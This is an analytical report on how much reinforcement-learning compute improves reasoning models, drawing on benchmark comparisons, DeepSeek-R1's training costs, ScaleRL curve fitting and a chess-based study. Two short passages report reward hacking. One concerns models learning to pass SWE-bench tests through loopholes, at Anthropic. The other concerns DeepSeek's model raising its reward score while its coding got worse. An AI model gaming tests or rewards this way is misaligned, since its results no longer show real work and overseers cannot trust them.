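In percentage points, the gains range from 5.5 on GPQA Diamond to 26 on ARC-AGI-2. The first four gains are much more similar when measured in odds, with the odds of a correct answer roughly doubling on each benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 is the outlier. Its result is also one of the more reliable ones because ARC Prize verified the score. Gemini 3 Pro also did far better on long tasks. In a simulated year of running a vending-machine business, it finished with an average of $5,478, compared with $574 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

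OpenAI's charts also show the odds doubling on AIME with each tenfold increase in RL compute. But a new base model could have produced much of Gemini 3 Pro's gain, so the gain doesn't show that it had ten times as much RL as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better factual recall again suggests that a new base model contributed. The score on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, rose from 54.5% to 72.1%.

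Deep Think is a cleaner comparison because it changes how Gemini 3 answers, not how Google trained it. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind report in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 37.5% to 41.0% and on ARC-AGI-2 from 31.1% to 45.1%. The model could also execute code in the ARC-AGI-2 run, so longer thinking may not explain all of that gain.

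### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the value of reasoning training

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, four months after the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that users often call Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the model's training data or method, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) notes, however, that the model's system card, which describes its testing and safety, mentions RL. The newsletter called the release a solid improvement but "not a step change".

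Epoch AI's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor assumes that the two differ only in reasoning training. Epoch AI finds this plausible because Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes the model without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI calls its measure the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, Epoch AI took a family of ordinary models whose pretraining compute is roughly known and fitted an S-shaped curve to their scores. It then read off how much pretraining compute would give the reasoning model's score and divided that by the older model's compute. If each tenfold increase in pretraining adds $b$ to the log-odds, the gain is approximately

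$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{(L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}})/b}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ are the log-odds of the two models' scores. Suppose that reasoning raises a score from 50% to 75%, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. If $b$ is also 1.10, the improvement is worth ten times the pretraining compute. If $b$ is only half as large, it is worth 100 times. A small change in the slope of the curve therefore changes the answer enormously, and Epoch AI had few models with which to fit it. That is one reason why its central estimate of tenfold comes with a range of 1 to 100.

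The estimate may be too low. Newer models in a family usually have better algorithms as well as more compute, but the curve was fitted as if compute caused all of their improvement. This overstates the effect of extra pretraining, so less of it seems necessary to match a reasoning model. However, the gain also includes the benefit of longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model, and this could make the estimate too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on practice problems for AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

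Epoch AI thought that early reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. If that is right, developers got the equivalent of a tenfold increase in pretraining with very little extra training compute. This is some of the best support for the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the first increases in RL spending would bring huge gains.

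Under Epoch AI's even split between training and longer thinking, each contributed a factor of about 3.2 to a tenfold gain, since the two factors multiply. Ord's correction for answer length reduces the share due to training.

His numbers for MATH level 5 suggest by how much. Using up to 30 times as many tokens added 28 percentage points, or 19 points for each tenfold increase in length:

$$\frac{28}{\log_{10} 30} \approx 19$$

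At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking would gain about 6 points from its answers being twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord's figure for the gain from training at equal length is also about 6 points, so training would account for only half of the model's lead in that mode.

Longer answers still accounted for most of the benefit when Ord replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve. But his comparison does not show what happens when a developer gives an existing reasoning model ten times as much RL. The extra training might raise the whole line, make it steeper or let the model use even longer answers.

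### Where longer reasoning helped less

Epoch AI also compared reasoning and ordinary models on many other benchmarks. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of them and scored more than five points higher on most of the rest.

Scores barely changed on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suggests that developers find it hard to optimise models for such tasks. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a story is engaging. GeoBench answers are easy to check, but recognising the place probably depends more on how well the model interprets images, and developers had put less effort into image interpretation than into mathematics.

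Neither explanation fits every result. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another test that uses images. Several also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which rewards creative answers to open-ended questions, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and OpenAI had probably trained it with more compute. Epoch AI still expected the largest gains on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and noted that benchmarks overrepresent such tasks.

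Extended thinking helped Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, much more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. With extended thinking, the model scored 75.5% on AIME and 79.6% on GPQA Diamond, according to the *Gemini 2.5* report. Without it, the model scored 33.9% and 74.9%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025). Extended thinking therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by six on AIME, but by only about 1.35 on GPQA Diamond after correcting for guessing.

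Techzine's *Thinking too long makes AI models dumber* reports that Anthropic researchers built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. The researchers found this effect in leading models from several companies.

### Anthropic's gains in coding and long tasks

Anthropic chose different training goals from its rivals. It said it had optimised Claude 3.7 Sonnet "somewhat less" for competition mathematics and programming and more for the tasks businesses use language models for. The scores reflect that choice. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified (77.2% against 76.2%) but much lower on Humanity's Last Exam (13.7% against 37.5%).

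Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes another source of improvement, which the company calls "action scaling". Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to keep calling tools and reacting to the results until it finished an open-ended task. On OSWorld, which tests computer use by mouse and keyboard, the model started at about the same level as its predecessor but pulled ahead as both took more steps. In the video game Pokémon Red, earlier Claude models got stuck near the start, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the game's badges.

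Pokémon also shows how much long tasks depend on the software around a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue in May 2025, after 813 hours. An independent developer improved the supporting software during that run. A second run, with the finished software and a slightly newer version of the model, took half as long. The software also gave Gemini information from the game's memory as text, because the model struggled to read the screen. Gemini's and Claude's results therefore can't be used to rank the two models.

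The table shows the scores of successive Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI* gives the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kanchwala's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives the scores for the 4.5 models.

| Model | Release | Score | Months since the model above | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
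| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% | 3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 2 | 1.3 |

The odds of solving a task rose 2.6-fold in nine months. Progress was fastest at the start, but it did not slow steadily if we account for the uneven gaps between releases. The last two gains are too small to measure precisely with 500 tasks, and the final one compares a Sonnet model with one from Anthropic's more expensive Opus line.

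Anthropic got Claude 4's best SWE-bench scores without extended thinking, which it did use for AIME. The model could still use a lot of inference compute on SWE-bench by taking many steps to run commands and edit files. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model did the work properly, because RL can teach it to pass tests by exploiting loopholes. Anthropic found that the Claude 4 models were 65% less likely to do this than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks prone to this behavior. Anthropic also reported that a customer, Rakuten, had Opus 4 work on a programming project for seven hours.

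Six months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* attributed part of the model's gain to less backtracking and repetition. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Under Ord's rule, RL compute grows with the square of the factor by which token use falls, so this reduction would imply about 17 times as much RL compute. But the rule assumes that nothing else changed, and Opus 4.5 is probably a larger model that does more computation per token. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for it, compared with $15 for Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4.5 was priced the same as Sonnet 4, output cost fell by about 60%.

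*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that models with similar accuracy on a task often used very different numbers of tokens. This is another reason for caution, because a developer may be able to cut wasted tokens without much more RL.

Opus 4.5 did well in independent tests. Artificial Analysis gave it 60 on its combined index with reasoning switched off, the highest score of any model without reasoning, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. It also overtook Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 about a week after that model's release, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

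This pace fits Amodei's prediction of rapid early gains but does not confirm his explanation. He expected companies to improve quickly by spending far more on RL. In public, Anthropic has instead emphasised task choice, training for tool use, better memory and more efficient reasoning. It may have raised its RL budget a hundredfold over the same period, or by much less.

### One gain, many possible returns

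Gemini 3 Pro's odds of solving a SWE-bench task were 2.2 times those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the missing compute figures, we can't calculate how much of this gain to expect from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The table therefore shows how much each such increase would have multiplied the odds under different assumptions about what Google did.

| Increase in RL compute | If RL produced the whole gain | If RL produced half the gain in log-odds |
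|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The highest return would be far better than anything on OpenAI's training charts for o1 and o3, and the lowest would be a sharp decline. Google has published nothing that rules out either. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell whether RL had caught up with pretraining at Google or Anthropic by the end of 2025, as Josh You's forecast required for a slowdown in 2026.

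A developer could settle the question by training two copies of one base model, giving one of them ten times as much RL, and plotting both copies' scores against the length of their answers. Ord notes that outsiders can't substitute public models for those copies. Each new release includes improvements besides RL, so comparing releases would make RL look more effective than it was.

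## Open models and published experiments: returns where the compute is known

Outsiders can't test how Gemini or Claude would respond to ten times as much RL, but several groups have published experiments of this kind on smaller models. These experiments show how the return changes as one model receives more RL. Some developers of open-weight models have also disclosed how much compute their RL used, and their figures show how little the early open reasoning models needed.

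### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek first gave a figure for R1's training cost on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model*. R1-Zero, which was trained by RL alone, took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and preparing its training data took 5,000. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a total cost of $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

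That total leaves out the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and earlier trials on a smaller model. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and cost about $5.3 million at the same rental price.

Dario Amodei remarked that, early on, spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. R1-Zero fits this remark, since its large gain on AIME came from RL that cost only $202,000.

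The gains were largest on the kinds of problems DeepSeek used for RL. The table compares R1 with the ordinary chat version of V3, which has the same base model. The last column corrects for guessing on GPQA Diamond.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 2.0 |
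| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 1.3 |

DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because the tests take so long to run that they slow down training. The small gain on SWE-bench Verified suggests skill at competition problems did not carry over strongly to fixing real software. The table may understate the effect of reasoning training, since DeepSeek had already trained the chat version of V3 on outputs from its R1 series.

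DeepSeek also had trouble using RL on tasks that a program can't grade. For general requests, it used a second model to score how helpful each answer was. In one run, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. In 2025, DeepSeek could run RL for thousands of steps on mathematics and code but only hundreds on general requests, which is early evidence on Helen Toner's question of where else developers could grade answers automatically.

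### Two estimates of R1's RL compute

Before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that R1-Zero's RL had used $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 20% as much as pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 3.75%. The estimates differ because Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model generated, and because the lower share compares GPU-hours, not FLOP.

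Epoch AI used the formula

$$\text{RL FLOP} = \text{steps} \times \text{answers per step} \times \text{tokens per answer} \times \text{active parameters} \times 8$$

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 8 stands for about four operations per active parameter to generate a token and four to train on it. DeepSeek had not yet stated the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI took it from the company's earlier work and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. According to DeepSeek's later figures, the guess was 128 times too high.

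| | Epoch AI's estimate | With DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| RL compute at 4,000 tokens per answer | $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |
| Share of pretraining FLOP | 20% | 0.2% |

The published GPU-hours also rule out the higher estimate. At the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed for an H800, 101,000 GPU-hours allow at most $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. No training run gets close to peak speed, and V3's pretraining reached about 23% of it.

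The corrected figure of $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP is probably too low, because it would mean the chips ran at only about 1% of their peak speed. RL does waste chip time, but Epoch AI considered even 5% unrealistically low. The answers probably averaged more than 4,000 tokens, because they became much longer late in the run. If the chips had worked as efficiently as in pretraining, they would have performed about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The true figure probably lies between these two values, or between 0.2% and 4% of pretraining compute.

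Josh You used Epoch AI's figure as a rough guide to o1 when forecasting that RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, so the correction affects that forecast. From the lower starting points, RL compute would take 14 to 21 months to catch up if it still grew tenfold every four months. If o1 used about as much RL compute as R1-Zero, the date would move from about April 2026 to between July 2026 and February 2027.

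### Why cheap RL runs can score well

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning are also open-weight models with published training details. The table's figures for both come from Epoch AI, which derived the FLOP from the developers' reports.

| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining | Learned first from the outputs of | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.8% of GPU-hours | – | AIME 2024 77.9%, GPQA Diamond 75.8% |
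| DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 H800-hours | 1.5% of GPU-hours | R1-Zero, among other sources | AIME 2024 79.8%, GPQA Diamond 71.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, about $10^{23}$ FLOP | under 1% of FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 | comparable to R1 and o1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | under 0.01% of FLOP | o3-mini | "impressive", according to Epoch AI |

Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage ran for 90 steps. With 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each, the model made about 46,000 attempts, less than 1% as many as R1-Zero.

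Nvidia and Microsoft could use so little compute for RL because their models had already learned from stronger ones. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to predict every token of a good solution, much as in pretraining. R1-Zero, by contrast, had to find its solutions by trial and error. Once one model has found good solutions, another can learn to imitate them with a small fraction of the compute. RL then starts from a model that already solves many of the problems, so more of its attempts earn a reward.

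DeepSeek's RL for R1 took 60% less chip time than its RL for R1-Zero, and R1 scored slightly higher on AIME. DeepSeek started R1 from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, using a few thousand worked examples. Partway through R1's training, it collected about 800,000 good answers, three-quarters of them solutions to reasoning problems, and trained on those. That step alone raised the AIME score from 74.0% to 78.1% and the score on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, from 25.6% to 44.8%.

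DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 answers to turn six smaller Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models without any further RL. Those answers contain about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining. Epoch AI suggested that this ease of imitation might explain why companies such as OpenAI wanted to keep their models' reasoning secret.

Others built on DeepSeek's models even more cheaply. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepScaleR, whose developers reported using 3,800 hours on A100 chips for about $4,500, and Open-RS3, which took 96 hours on slower A40 chips. These figures exclude the RL behind the DeepSeek models that the two projects started from.

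Even a model that skips fine-tuning may learn a little from other models during pretraining. DeepSeek says that some web pages in V3's pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

Cheap open models are therefore poor evidence of a high return on RL compute, because the published cost covers only the last part of the training behind their scores. They also complicate Amodei's prediction that fewer companies would be able to build competitive reasoning models as RL budgets rose. A small developer can stay close behind the leaders by imitating their models, if it can get the outputs. Imitation does not show what another tenfold increase in RL would do for the leading model, which has no stronger model to copy. Open weights do not help with that question either, because they show a model's size and structure but not how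 long it trained.

### ScaleRL and the S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance changes as the same model receives more RL. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model went through the problems repeatedly. They held back 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The share of correct answers is the pass rate, $R$. It followed the curve

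$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is RL compute and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point, so a higher $B$ packs the gain into a narrower range of compute.

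In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 70% and reaches the halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, with $B = 1$.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase (points) | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.5% | – | – |
| 100 | 24.5% | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 20.5 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 65.5% | 20.5 | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 69.5% | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 70.0% | 0.4 | 0.02 |

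The gain from each tenfold increase in compute grows at first and then shrinks almost to nothing. Converting the scores to log-odds does not remove the decline, so it is not just the effect of scores approaching 100%. This model stops improving at 70%, and more RL of the same kind would not help it solve the remaining problems.

R1-Zero's training shows one way gains can run out. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the model quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and then stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level kept climbing, from about 55% to 90%. When the set of training problems is fixed, the model stops learning from a growing share of them. Khatri and colleagues found that permanently dropping problems with a pass rate of 90% or more raised the level at which performance plateaued.

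### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they had tested into a recipe called ScaleRL. To test whether the curve could predict a long run, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the prediction. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, a $B$ of 1.70 and a halfway point of 10,909 GPU-hours.

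Putting these values into the formula shows how much the test could reveal:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

The model had already made 93% of its total gain when the prediction began. According to the formula, the second half of the run could add at most 3 percentage points, not much more than the 2-point margin of error the researchers estimated for the ceiling. The result is still useful because it shows that RL can run for this long without breaking down. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The result also counts against another common formula, the power law, which predicted an impossible ceiling of 100% from the same data.

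The fitted curve implies that raising RL from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours brought about half of the total gain, and that the next tenfold increase would bring only about 2%. It rises from 10% to 90% of the gain over a range of

$$81^{1/B} = 81^{1/1.70} \approx 13$$

or a 13-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, from which Toby Ord measured a steady slope, show no such flattening over a 10,000-fold increase.

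Several differences could explain the contrast. The ScaleRL model had learned from examples of reasoning before RL began, which probably replaced some of the early gains from RL. Its training also used the same problems and the same limit on answer length throughout. OpenAI may have added new problems, let o3 think for longer, and started from a better base model. Each change would move training to a new curve with a higher ceiling. A series of S-curves, each starting before the last flattens, can look like one straight line.

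In another ScaleRL experiment, raising the maximum answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the performance ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but it also increased the compute needed to reach half of the total gain from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, after 10,000 GPU-hours the model with shorter answers had made 93% of its total gain, while the model with longer answers had made only 44%. A developer comparing short runs could easily choose the method with the lower ceiling.

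A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted its progress up to 45,000.

The longest ScaleRL run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, on newer chips and with a much smaller model, so it took RL further relative to the model's size. It was still small by commercial standards. If half of Grok 4's estimated training time went to RL, xAI used over 1,000 times as many GPU-hours.

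### A change of precision that raised the ceiling

One of the largest improvements came from correcting a rounding problem. During RL, some chips generate the model's attempts while others update its parameters. The two groups run different software, which calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio between these probabilities to weight each token's effect on the update, so small errors can distort what the model learns.

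The Chinese company MiniMax had found that the mismatch was worst in the model's final layer, and corrected it by computing that layer with more precise 32-bit numbers. When Khatri and colleagues tested the same correction, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If those curves are right, no amount of extra compute would have brought the uncorrected model to 0.61.

Both ceilings are extrapolated from runs of a few thousand GPU-hours. The correction's benefit also depended on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed it from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but Llama 4 Scout did worse. They kept the correction because it protected against instability under other conditions.

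MiniMax had trained its reasoning model M1 with both its correction and a new way of weighting updates. ScaleRL adopted both. When the researchers compared existing recipes, MiniMax's recipe also followed its predicted curve as they trained for longer.

These results support Epoch AI's view that developers have probably made RL more efficient since o1 and o3. They also show that one flattening curve would not prove that RL in general had reached a limit, because a developer can raise the ceiling by changing the model, the problems or the method.

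### Straight lines and S-curves in 2026

An S-curve implies that the gains from RL will eventually end, while a straight line on a logarithmic axis does not. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested which predicts better. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. A second copy also received 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

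Within the first 200 steps, the two formulas fitted the data almost equally well. Later, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the copy also trained on programming began to level off, as the S-curve had predicted. The predictions for mathematics and for the average of all tests were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were much less reliable for programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training.

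Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the close fit. They model RL as shifting probability towards strategies that work. Under simplifying assumptions, a short stretch of the resulting curve is close to both a straight line and an S-curve, with an error that grows with the square of the stretch's length. A straight line over one or two orders of magnitude is therefore weak evidence that the same return will continue.

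The wording of results can also mislead. *DeepSearch* (2025), which proposes a rival training method, describes the gains of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that received 16,000 GPU-hours of RL as "marginal as computational investment grows exponentially". That description would also fit a model that made the same gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

Compute grew by less than 2x in the Qwen test, exactly 2x in the 100,000 GPU-hour run and nearly 3x in the Llama 4 Scout run. A 2x increase is only 0.3 orders of magnitude. None of these tests shows that anyone can predict the effect of a 10x increase.

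Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) includes a chart of RL scaling, which is rare for a large commercial model. The model's success on its training problems rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy also improved smoothly on tasks the model had not seen in training. Meta described its progress as "smooth, predictable gains".

The chart measures RL in steps, which take different amounts of compute depending on answer length, and the post gives no absolute amount of compute, so readers cannot calculate the return per tenfold increase in FLOP. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on tests such as AIME the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. The result is evidence against the idea that RL had stopped working in large models by April 2026. However, Meta published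 it in a launch announcement, and companies are more likely to publish a smooth curve than a disappointing one.

### How the base model changes the return

Most RL experiments start from a finished base model, so they can't show how pretraining affects the gain from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both stages in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the final stage, RL on chess puzzles, a model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

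Chess has a small vocabulary of moves and an exact way to check the answers. This made it affordable to run RL from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining. The results fitted the formula

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The first term gives the pass rate at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $g(N,T)$ is the return on each tenfold increase in RL compute.

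Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more data also improved faster as RL continued. The number of pretraining tokens affected the return on RL compute more than model size did. If large language models behave the same way, that return varies with the base model. Gemini 3 Pro's new base model, for example, could have raised both its score before RL and its gains from RL.

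The study also estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because RL did little to improve a weak model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

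Commercial developers can't use these percentages as targets. The calculations stopped at $10^{21}$ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the largest training runs of 2025, and the best share was still rising at that point. The formula also applies only before scores level off, because it is a straight line with no ceiling. The measured return fell when strong models approached the maximum score on easy puzzles.

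Shen and colleagues tested the main pattern on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 versions pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. This makes the pattern less likely to be specific to chess, though the model was still far smaller than R1.

### Whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve

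Ryan Greenblatt had left open whether RL only brings out abilities that a pretrained model already has. Researchers test this by comparing success on a single attempt, called pass@1, with the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, called pass@$N$. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose that a base model solves one problem half of the time and another only once in 200 attempts. Its average pass@1 is about 25%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@1024 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

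In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts. Others found that prolonged RL let a model solve new problems. Both effects appeared in the 2026 experiments.

In the chess study, RL steadily raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@16 for the larger models. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves the model had preferred from the start.

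Cheng and colleagues most often found that RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics alone raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the training included programming problems. RL seems most likely to widen the range of problems a model can solve on tasks where it rarely succeeds at first, but the training problems and the base model also matter.

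They also compared the strategies in the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after RL. In samples of equal size, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster search. The base model might have produced that method with more attempts, so its absence does not prove that RL created it.

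Results with very many attempts also need care because a model can guess the right answer. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model that gives more varied wrong answers can therefore appear to solve more problems than it can reason through. Cheng and colleagues note other work showing that comparisons can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

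Meta reported that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 during Muse Spark's RL, and concluded that reliability had improved without a loss of diversity. Meta's chart covers only the training problems, so it does not show whether the model kept its diversity on new ones. For most users, one reliable answer is more useful than a correct answer among 1,024 attempts. But a loss of diversity could limit further RL, because with the usual method a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt.

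## How numerical forecasts of AI progress scored

Outsiders can check forecasts of benchmark scores, unlike most forecasts about a company's RL compute. Since late 2024, many benchmark forecasts have come from three sources: readers of the website AI Digest, the *AI 2027* scenario, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. AI Digest's readers came close on most benchmarks for the end of 2025, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Most forecasts for the end of 2026 were much too low, especially in mathematics.

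### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest opened its survey around the time of the o3 announcement in December 2024 and added o3's scores to the background information several weeks later. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The 421 respondents came mainly from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of these, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of that group had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

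People with these views tend to expect rapid progress, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed. The organisers also chose questions to suit the theory that AI will soon speed up its own development, so about half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | With o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
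|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from security competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |

METR's RE-Bench has seven problems, such as making a piece of chip software run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a human expert's solution. Respondents expected models to score slightly above the experts within a year, and they were right. The result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

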